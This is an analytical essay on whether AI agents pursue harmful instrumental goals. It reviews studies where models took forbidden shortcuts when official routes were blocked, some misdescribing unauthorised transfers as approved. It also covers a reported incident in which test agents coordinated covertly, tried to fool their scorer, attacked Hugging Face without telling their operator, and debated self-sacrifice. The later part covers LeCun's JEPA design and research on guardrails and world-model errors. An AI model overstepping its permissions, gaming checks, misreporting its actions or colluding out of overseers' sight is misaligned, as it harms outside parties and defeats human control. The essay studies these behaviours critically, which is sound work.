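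Summerfield and colleagues think much AI research makes similar mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, rarely defines what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and had to operate it because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web.

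They object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a normal office. They compare the shutdown tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. The model may waver between the two, but nobody would take that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

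This is a good criticism of how people have used these tests, though the blackmail study did have a control. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They point out that agents already form goals that nobody gave them. An agent fixing a program may decide by itself to download software it needs, which is a welcome instrumental goal. The important question is what agents do when people have forbidden the useful step.

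### When the honest route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a test that avoids several of these problems. They gave ten models seven fairly dull office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without finance department approval. Nobody threatened to replace the model or asked it to play a character. A program checked what the model had done, so the results did not depend mainly on someone's interpretation of its writing.

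The researchers ran each job in eight versions, changing one thing at a time. Every model did every version three times, making 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models were responsible for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The version of the job also made a large difference:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
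|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with a vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was allowed, the models used it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't, as we would expect if they were choosing it as a means to an end. But calling the task critical made no difference. If the models were weighing the value of the job against a fixed penalty for breaking the rules, we would expect them to break the rules more often when the job mattered more.

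Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model had used the shortcut to get its job done. In 74 of these it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. For example, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A few models misdescribed their actions. A Gemini model, for instance, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers found no sign of a coherent plan against users.

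In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the official route was again blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4, and so did an approved way to report that they were stuck. These safeguards are easy to add, and each prevented most of the violations, as LeCun would expect. But 4 failures in 18 runs would still be too many where a violation could cause serious harm.

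None of these tests can show what goals a model has, if any. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that a model that writes about evading shutdown may not have a corresponding internal goal, or one that lasts across situations. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings to find out.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They concluded that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is improbable. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to the real world. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author, are affiliated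 with the Future of Life Institute and have no obvious reason to play down the danger. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and a year later some newer models caused trouble outside the laboratory.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found each other on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test.

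The agents were trying to pass the test, which gave each of them a security problem and used an automatic scorer to check the solution. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible, and many agents concluded that theirs was one of them. They began looking for ways to make the scorer accept false solutions. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, wrote that they had a cheat for every problem within four hours and then worked together for days to get it past the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, seemingly without any hostility toward the company.

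Huckins (2026), in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had inadvertently trained its models to cheat and to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also attributes the incident to the agents' persistence. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the company explained that the agents rarely "gave up" and that some tried riskier methods as they put more effort into reasoning. This fault is hard to remove because customers usually want agents to be persistent.

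According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but also that its own task was impossible, that others were doing it and that they should continue. Another deleted nothing at Hugging Face because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its access. A handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, but none did.

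The agents also encouraged one another to make sacrifices. One asked another to accept "permadeath", meaning that the second agent's run would fail so that others could learn something. Agents with a strong survival instinct would presumably have been harder to persuade. The incident supports LeCun's claim that AI has no such instinct by nature, but it also shows that agents can do harm without one.

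There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the terms and limited them to a single week of the agents' activity, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk said that the AI doing the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

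### LeCun's reading of the incident

In Fortune on 1 October 2026, LeCun blamed the incidents on poor security. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. They were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments for running software safely, but he said these were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity, and he called the incidents "totally preventable".

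There is good evidence for the last point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, weeks before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

In the same interview LeCun attacked the people who warn about AI. He called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". The movement tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about AI. He called Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, "completely deluded". He also thinks Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are needlessly frightening the public, and that their warnings are terrible marketing. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but they don't show whether the warnings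 are true.

LeCun said that the agents did what they had been asked, but OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". He presumably meant that OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit security weaknesses, and they had done so. But in that sense, Russell's robot also does what it has been asked when it disables the human and fetches the coffee. Instrumental convergence predicts that an ordinary task can lead to harm without any malice in the machine. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

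The incident is therefore evidence against the view that dangerous goals have to be designed in. It is much weaker evidence about existential threats, the subject of LeCun's original claim. The agents were trying to cheat in a test, not to take over anything larger, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. They were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so we may learn little from them about agents doing everyday tasks such as preparing a tax return. Cotra was much more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though it is unclear how to measure that.

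The fact that such behaviour can be prevented doesn't count against instrumental convergence either. The coffee robot's behaviour can also be prevented, for example by locking it in the kitchen. The disagreement is about whether such measures will still work when machines are much better at escaping.

LeCun gave other reasons for calm in Seoul on 12 October. According to Park, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But the agents at OpenAI caused harm through their actions, and a model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer might still break into one to finish a job. Bengio was still worried in late November, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer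 Yoshua Bengio says*.

### What would tell the readings apart

It would be useful to give the same models impossible problems again in a secure copy of the test, this time with a clear rule against touching outside systems and an approved way to report that a problem had no solution. If the attacks stopped, LeCun could blame OpenAI's preparation. If many of the agents read the rule and attacked outside systems anyway, it would be hard to argue that they were only doing what they had been asked. The follow-up with the Gemini models suggests that the attacks would become much rarer but might not stop.

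Testing agents with different goals would also help. If instrumental convergence is right, agents with very different jobs, such as bookkeeping or planning deliveries, will also seek forbidden access and avoid oversight when this helps them. If only agents trained on hacking tests with flawed scoring do so, the cause is more likely to be a bad habit from training, which engineers could remove. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the problem is not confined to one company. But all four may reward their models in similar ways, and METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and examine their training data to find out.

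Finally, the two readings lead to different predictions for the next few years. If the main cause is bad security, incidents should become rarer as the laboratories improve their sandboxes, even as agents become more capable. If capable agents tend to look for ways around obstacles to their goals, each improvement may work only until a better agent comes along. OpenAI closed one of the agents' channels of communication in early July, and the agents had opened another by 8 July. LeCun could discount this example, because it was a single repair by a company he already considers bad at security.

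## How LeCun's objective-driven AI would work

LeCun said leaky sandboxes were to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but he would also build the agents differently. His machine would have explicit safety conditions and check every plan against them before acting. He described most of the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he called a position paper, not a technical one. He did not claim to have invented its individual ideas, some of which control engineers have used since the 1950s.

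### The six modules

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife from a drawer to a chopping board while someone is making tea. LeCun's design divides the work among six modules.

The perception module turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. It keeps only what matters for the job, such as where a person is standing, and leaves out details such as the pattern on her jumper.

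The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if a robot swung its arm to the left. LeCun calls it a kind of simulator. It has to allow for several possible futures, because a person might reach for either the milk or the kettle.

The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, along with the cost of each.

The cost module gives every state a single number, which LeCun describes as the machine's level of "discomfort". The module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers design the intrinsic cost, and learning can't change it. The critic learns to predict the future intrinsic cost by comparing earlier states in memory with the costs that followed them. If a motor overheated after the robot lifted a heavy pan, the critic could learn to predict a high cost the next time the robot picks up that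 pan.

The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task.

The configurator also affects safety. Each part of the cost module is a weighted sum of smaller costs:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Here s is a state, the ICs are intrinsic costs, and the TCs are the critic's trainable costs. The configurator sets the weights u and v. Engineers fix what each intrinsic cost measures, but the configurator controls how much it counts at any moment. This flexibility can be useful, since a robot that cuts hair has to bring scissors closer to people than a robot that cuts carrots does.

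*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary Meta AI published a few months before the paper, listed how to build and train the configurator among the open questions. The paper describes what the configurator should do but gives much less detail on how it would learn to do it.

LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be protected from both learning and "external modifications", so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. In 2019 he had told Russell that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever they see bad effects. The two positions are compatible if people correct the machine through the trainable part, or replace the fixed part while the machine is off. But a mistake in the fixed part would be harder to correct than he suggested in 2019.

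### How the machine plans

The robot plans by trial and error in its world model. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total and tries again. LeCun thinks people plan in much the same way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that we plan physical tasks by imagining the outcome of a series of actions, and that this planning has little to do with language.

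In later talks LeCun separated the task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, from the guardrails. With that distinction, the planning problem is to choose actions a(0), …, a(T−1) that minimise

the sum, for t = 1 to T, of C(s(t)) + w₁G₁(s(t)) + … + wₖGₖ(s(t)),

where s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

C is now the task cost alone, each G is a guardrail cost with weight w, f is the world model, and T is the number of steps the robot looks ahead. LeCun (2023) specified in slides for a talk at MIT that the guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted sequence of states. A plan that ends with the knife safely on the board could therefore still be bad because of what happens on the way.

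The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of its best plan, then looks at the world again and makes a new plan. If the person steps back from the counter, the next plan can account for that. Engineers call this method model-predictive control. The main difference between LeCun's version and the classical one is that his machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

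For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. In Meta AI's example, a cook making crêpes first plans to fetch the ingredients, mix them and fry the batter. Each step becomes a subgoal for a more detailed plan, down to the movements of the cook's hands. LeCun's machine would therefore create subgoals all the time, and Hinton thinks the ability to create subgoals will lead an intelligent agent to value its own survival.

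Planning is slow, and the machine has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode for familiar tasks. The machine trains a separate network to reproduce the actions that planning would have chosen, much as a driver learns to change gears without thinking. In this mode the machine acts without using the world model or the cost module, so LeCun's promise about guardrails can apply only to actions the machine has planned. Behavior learned from safe plans will probably be safe in similar situations, but the machine doesn't check it again before acting.

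### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose the kitchen robot has two ways to reach the chopping board. The fast plan takes 4 seconds and brings the knife within 0.2 metres of the person. The slow plan takes 10 seconds and keeps it at least 1 metre away. Each second adds a penalty of 1, and a guardrail requires the knife to stay at least 0.5 metres from the person.

Engineers could make the guardrail a weighted penalty, which adds to a plan's cost in proportion to how far the knife comes inside the limit. The fast plan breaks the limit by 0.3 metres, so with a weight of 10, its total cost is 4 + 10 × 0.3 = 7. Engineers could instead make the guardrail a hard constraint, so that the robot rejects any plan that breaks the limit, however low its other costs.

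| Plan | Closest distance | Cost with a weight of 10 | Cost with a weight of 100 | With a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 m | 7 | 34 | Not allowed |
| Slow | 1 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a weight of 10, the robot takes the fast plan and passes the knife within 0.2 metres of the person. Any weight above 20 prevents this, but only as long as each second adds 1 to the cost. If a pot is boiling over and the robot has to put down the knife before it can help, each second might add 10. With a weight of 100, the fast plan then has a cost of 40 + 30 = 70 and the slow one has a cost of 100, so the robot takes the fast plan again.

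Under a hard constraint, the robot takes the slow plan however urgent the job is. But if the person suddenly steps towards the robot, so that the knife will be within half a metre of her whatever the robot does, no plan meets the constraint, and the engineers need to have given the robot another rule for such cases. A robot with a large enough penalty instead of a hard constraint would move the knife away from her as fast as it could.

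Hard constraints can also make the search more difficult. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change to its plan would change the cost and adjust the plan accordingly. With a penalty, moving the knife a centimetre further from the person lowers the cost slightly, but with a yes-or-no rule, moving it from 0.2 to 0.21 metres makes no difference, so the actor can't calculate which way to adjust the plan. LeCun accepts that costs with sudden jumps may need other search methods, such as trying many plans and discarding the bad ones.

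It is not entirely clear which kind of guardrail LeCun has in mind. The 2022 paper uses weighted sums. The MIT slides call guardrails "immutable objective terms", but a term can be immutable and still be outweighed, as the robot's penalty is when the pot boils over. In more recent slides, LeCun (2026) wrote that the machine searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which is how engineers usually describe a hard constraint.

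### Safe by design

In his slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun wrote that AI systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). Fine-tuning is the further training that companies give a large language model (LLM) so that it answers politely and refuses dangerous requests. This makes bad answers less likely, but in LeCun's view an LLM may still give one when a question is unlike those in its training. An objective-driven machine would test each plan against its guardrails when choosing what to do, so it could not output a plan that violates them.

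The kitchen robot's engineers could point to the line that sets the 0.5-metre limit, whereas a company that fine-tunes a chatbot can't list in advance everything the chatbot will refuse to do. If the constraint is hard and the search works properly, LeCun's claim about plans is true almost by definition. But the claim is about predicted states, so the person's safety also depends on whether the world model correctly predicts where the knife will go.

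LeCun wants some guardrails to be much broader than a minimum distance. In August 2025, Hinton suggested that AI would need something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He wanted engineers to build in empathy and submission to humans as guardrails, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals and people, including parents' drive to protect their children.

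The 2022 paper had already suggested that a robot's intrinsic cost could make it find human pain unpleasant and human company and praise rewarding. Terms like these are harder to write than a distance in metres, because the robot first has to recognise what people feel. The submission and empathy guardrails can also conflict, so engineers need to decide in advance which comes first if one person orders the robot to hurt another.

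In the paper, LeCun also suggests giving robots versions of "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", meaning costs for physical overload, a low battery and extreme heat, for example. This is surprising because he had told the BBC years earlier that nobody would build robots with such drives. The drives are sensible and mostly harmless, and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already has something like one of them. But together they amount to a mild, deliberate survival instinct, so LeCun has to rely on the guardrails being stronger than the robot's drive to keep its battery charged.

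### How JEPA learns a world model

All of this depends on a good world model, and LeCun considers building one the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He wants machines to learn one largely by watching, as babies do. A baby doesn't need labeled examples to learn that unsupported objects fall.

The obvious method is to show a machine the start of a video and have it predict the rest, pixel by pixel. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that no one can predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder first reduces each scene to a representation, a list of numbers that describes it more abstractly. A predictor then tries to predict the representation of the next scene from the present one. For a machine that acts, the training error is

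‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

where x is what the machine sees now, a is its action and y is what it sees next. Enc is the encoder, and Pred does the job of f in the planning formula. The encoder can drop the leaves and keep the position of the car.

This method fails if the encoder gives every scene the same representation, because the predictor is then always right but the machine has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun's remedy is to train the encoder to keep as much information about each scene as possible while also making the next scene easy to predict. One method, VICReg, does this by requiring each number in the representation to vary from scene to scene and discouraging the numbers from duplicating one another.

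Some events cannot be predicted even in outline. When a car comes to a fork in the road, the machine may be unable to predict which branch the car will take. LeCun's design adds a variable for the missing information, such as 0 for left and 1 for right, and the predictor produces one future for each value. Training has to limit how much information this variable can hold, because otherwise it could contain the answer and the predictor would not need to learn anything.

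*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA, a version of the method, can recover the true structure of a simple world. LeJEPA prevents collapse by pushing its representations towards a bell-curve distribution. If the hidden facts about the world also follow independent bell curves and change in a certain regular way, the best possible representation contains exactly those facts, though it may be rotated, like an accurate map with no north arrow. The paper also proves that, within the class of worlds it studies, this guarantee holds only for the bell curve.

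They showed that a machine planning with such a map would choose the same actions as one that knew the true facts, provided that rotating the map doesn't change the costs. A guardrail about a knife and a person would not generally meet this condition, because it concerns a few particular facts. The rotation may have spread those facts across many of the numbers in the representation, so engineers would have to find them before they could write the guardrail.

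### How well the planners work

The best-known test with real robots used V-JEPA 2, a system Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Meta reported that arms using it could pick up unfamiliar objects and move them in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, in places where the system had not trained. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the arms still failed too often for a job like waiting tables.

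Most of the planning studies published in 2026 used simple simulations. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, had an agent either cross a square room through a door in a dividing wall or find its way through a small maze. A standard JEPA planner tries to make its predicted state resemble the goal, which can leave it stuck somewhere that looks close to the goal but is blocked off from it. The researchers trained the representation so that the distance between two states would reflect how many steps it takes to get from one to the other.

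Compared with the better of two standard methods in each test, this raised the success rate from 55 to 71 per cent in the room when the agent took small steps, from 89 to 96 per cent when it took larger ones, and from 54 to 63 per cent in the mazes. The mazes fitted on a four-by-four grid, and the best planner still failed in more than a third of them.

LeWorldModel, another JEPA system, learns directly from pixels. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested it on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block into a given position. The released version succeeded 90 per cent of the time. One more round of training raised this to 94 per cent. Further training kept improving the model's predictions, but the success rate stayed flat. The released version succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the block started in a part of the board that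 was rare in the training data, compared with 100 per cent in the most familiar parts.

LeWorldModel predicted the next state in a 3D cube task less accurately than a simple rule that everything keeps moving at its present speed. Extra training removed about 93 per cent of the prediction error in a two-room test without clearly affecting planning. Cheung and He also found that an unchanged model's success rate could vary by up to 26 percentage points depending on the random seed used for the test, so small differences between published figures may mean little.

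Planners of this kind tend to fail by stalling. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied several JEPA planners on block-pushing tasks in 15 settings. In 12 of these, at least 96 per cent of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the world model predicted that it was getting closer to the goal. Often the agent moved out and back without touching anything, saw the same scene, and made almost the same plan again. A different search method made the agent move more, but the block still stayed put in at least 90 per cent of the failures in the settings the researchers checked.

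A guardrail would also rely on the world model's predictions. A model that wrongly predicts that a block is moving might also wrongly predict that a knife will stay half a metre from someone's arm. Longer plans could make this worse. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much worse a JEPA planner's actions can be than the best possible ones. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps in the plan, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

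The simulated planners in these studies had no guardrails. They searched for actions that would bring them closer to a goal, and there were no people in the room or the maze to avoid. The results are some evidence that a machine can learn a world model and plan with it, but they don't test the guardrails that are supposed to make LeCun's design safe.

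## Whether guardrails in the objective would hold

In 2026 several research groups put safety rules into planners like the one LeCun proposes. Their simulated robots often broke the rules until the researchers accounted for errors in the world model. The groups tested only simple rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle, not the broader guardrails for empathy and submission that LeCun also wants.

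### Writing down kindness

The most detailed criticism of this part of the design is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on AI safety. Byrnes collected every specific statement in LeCun's paper about the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the machine's objective. He found a few paragraphs of examples and no method for writing such a cost.

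Some of the examples themselves worried him. If a robot built to avoid a low battery predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to flatter them or to find a charger it can use without their permission. LeCun also suggests making new experiences rewarding, which would give a robot a similar reason to escape a dull job. Removing these drives would not solve the problem, because a machine may need curiosity to learn, and a goal like designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to seek control.

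Byrnes points out that people, who get hungry and curious too, also have built-in motives for friendship and fairness. Many people are excellent colleagues, but a sociopath gets as hungry as anyone else, and treating him well doesn't make him kind. So the safety of LeCun's robot depends heavily on the terms in its objective that are supposed to make it care about people.

The paper mentions those terms only in passing, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them, and he invited LeCun to correct him. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The engineers train a neural network to predict these scores, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

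If the robot strapped people into beds and gave them an endless supply of heroin, they would be happy, feel no pain, and keep thanking the robot, so the network might give this scene a nearly perfect score. Byrnes thinks some failure of this kind is fairly likely, though he doesn't claim that a robot would do exactly this.

The network learned from ordinary scenes and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones, which a machine searching for a low cost will tend to find. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future situations. Even a perfect critic would reproduce every fault in the intrinsic cost, and a real one will add its own mistakes, especially about plans involving something new, such as a technology the machine has just invented. The engineers could penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in that, but he thinks the obvious versions would cripple the machine's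 ability to learn and do research.

One reader of his post objected that LeCun's cost module takes as input the world model's representation of a scene, not the raw video. This is a good point in LeCun's favor, because a representation might capture that the people in the beds are helpless even though the video mostly shows them smiling. Better world models should also represent people more accurately.

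Byrnes agreed that this might make the scoring more reliable, but he saw a new problem because the world model keeps learning. The meaning of the numbers in its representation can change, while the cost computed from them has to stay fixed. Suppose the seventh number measures the distance between a robot's knife and the nearest person, and a guardrail keeps it above 0.5. If further training makes the seventh number measure the kitchen's brightness instead, the robot can satisfy the guardrail in a bright kitchen even when the knife is close to someone.

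### Repairing the design and inspecting its plans

Roman Leventov suggested letting the higher levels of the world model change only between versions of the machine, so that people have time to check that the cost still means what they intended. That would help, but the machine would be less useful if it couldn't revise its broad picture of the world until the next release.

Leventov proposed a larger repair in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is the version of LeCun's world model that works at several levels of detail. Leventov would add an "Altruism Controller", which records how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from things like saving power or gaining resources. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. When a robot decides how to bend its elbow, saving power should usually matter most, but when it plans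 a whole day around people, their happiness should. If helping people normally accounts for 80 per cent of the appeal of the robot's daily plans but today accounts for 5 per cent, the controller would flag the drop and make the robot plan again at a higher level.

This could catch some bad plans without anyone defining kindness perfectly. But it wouldn't catch the heroin plan, because that plan scores well on the terms for helping people. Leventov suggests addressing that problem with extra critics, trained to judge whether a plan shows a sound grasp of ethics, psychology, physics and other fields. He admits that this would take an enormous research project, and that people disagree about several of these subjects. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

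Ivan Vendrov is more favourable to the design in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022). He likes that the machine makes an explicit plan using a world model that only makes predictions. If engineers can learn to read the model's internal states, they can inspect a plan before the machine carries it out and block it if it leads to a catastrophe. They could then reject the heroin plan even though the cost module scores it well. Vendrov thinks this gives the defenders "a big advantage", though a sufficiently powerful machine could learn what the engineers look for and avoid it.

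The advantage also depends on each module performing only its intended function. Vendrov warns that if engineers train the modules all together, the world model or the configurator could start to influence the choice of actions in ways that don't show up in the plan. He also expects safety to depend on how the modules interact, which nobody can work out from the design alone. He would therefore put more effort into testing the finished machine, as makers of self-driving cars do.

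In a reply reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun objected to people treating the problem as unsolvable, but he also wrote, "I'm not saying it's going to be easy". Byrnes considers human kindness decent evidence that a solution exists, and thinks LeCun is better qualified than most people to look for it. They disagree more about the order of work than about whether the problem can be solved. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species and putting off the question of whether it will care about people. He would stop the rest of the research until someone has answered that question.

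LeCun can also reasonably say that many robots don't need a formula for kindness. A kitchen robot would be safe enough for most kitchens if it kept its knife away from people, moved slowly and stopped when someone shouted, all of which engineers can measure. But this reply works best for machines with narrow jobs. LeCun expects machines that surpass people at everything, and a list of simple rules for such a machine would have the same gaps as the coffee robot's list of penalties.

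### Planning with a world model that makes mistakes

Even a perfectly written guardrail can fail if the world model is wrong. The kitchen robot's slow plan had a predicted gap of 1 metre between the knife and the person. If that prediction can be off by 0.6 metres, the real gap may be only 0.4 metres, which breaks the 0.5-metre rule.

Searching for the best plan makes such mistakes more common. If the world model recognises 99 out of 100 dangerous plans, a robot that considers only one dangerous plan has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If it considers 100, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. If the dangerous plans are also the fastest, the robot will then choose one of those that look safe. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but in practice similar plans will often share an error,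 so the exact figures would differ. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, describes the same tendency for planners to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin. If predictions can be off by 0.6 metres, the robot should accept only plans with a predicted gap of at least 1.1 metres. It would then reject the slow plan too and have to find a wider route or wait for the person to move.

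Engineers can estimate the margin from past errors. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated vehicles that park using overhead camera images. They compared the planner's predictions with what happened in 1,000 recorded drives kept out of the training data, and took the largest error in each drive, adjusted for how far ahead the planner was predicting. They set the margin to cover 951 of these drives. If a new drive resembles the recorded ones, the vehicle should stay within the margin at least 95 per cent of the time. Their planner also accepts a manoeuvre only if the vehicle could still stop safely partway through it.

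In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for simulated robot arms. One task was to move a cube without raising the gripper above 9 centimetres, and another was to move a rope around an obstacle. Both groups built on LeWorldModel, which LeCun helped to develop. The table compares their full methods with simpler planners that had the same rules but did not allow for prediction errors.

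| Task | Trials that broke the rule, no allowance for error | Trials that broke the rule, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube (Nath and colleagues) | 69–75% | 6% |
| Moving a rope (Nath and colleagues) | 22–31% | 0% |
| Parking a car (Kim and colleagues) | 36.5% | 0% |
| Parking a tractor and trailer (Kim and colleagues) | 41.7% | 0% |
| Parking a car, realistic images (Kim and colleagues) | 12.5% | 0% |

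These results are encouraging for LeCun. The safer planner also parked successfully more often in the parking tests, and the error margin barely increased planning time in the cube test. But the simpler planners show that a correct rule can fail when engineers trust the model's predictions. The parking planners in the middle column used a large penalty for predicted collisions, which is one of the two forms a guardrail could take in LeCun's design.

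Zero violations in 288 parking trials is also compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, which would be far too high for a car that parks twice a day. Kim and colleagues' guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that the planner has correctly recognised where they are. They also note that their 95 per cent figure does not automatically apply to the plan that scores best among many candidates. That plan is not a random sample, and it may have scored best because the model's predictions about it were unusually wrong.

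### When no safe plan is available

Wider margins can also backfire. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) had a small simulated robot drive to a series of goals without touching any hazards. The robot planned with a JEPA world model under a safety constraint that applied at every step. In the main comparison, 21 per cent of episodes still ended in a violation, compared with 25 per cent for two standard planners given the same computing time. That difference could be due to chance.

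On the easier course, which had eight hazards, raising the margin from zero to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57 to 7 per cent, though the robot also reached fewer goals. The harder course had ten hazards and ten vases. There, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres cut violations from 37 to 13 per cent, but 0.5 metres raised them to 43 per cent. With so many obstacles, the robot often couldn't find a plan that kept it that far from all of them.

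Most of these failures occurred because the planner had found no safe plan, rather than because it exploited its model's mistakes. The robot had no instructions for that case, so it carried out an unsafe plan. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, 93 to 98 per cent of the violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would be unsafe. When a plan passed the model's safety check, a violation soon followed on only about 4 steps in 10,000.

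LeCun could take some comfort from this, because the check was a good warning of danger and the robot mainly lacked a safe way to respond. Younger suggests handing control to a backup system, and the parking planner avoided the problem by always keeping a way to stop. Stopping is a good backup for a car in a car park, but it is harder to say what the backup should be for a machine that runs a power grid, where stopping could itself be disastrous.

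### When the model is wrong and gives no warning

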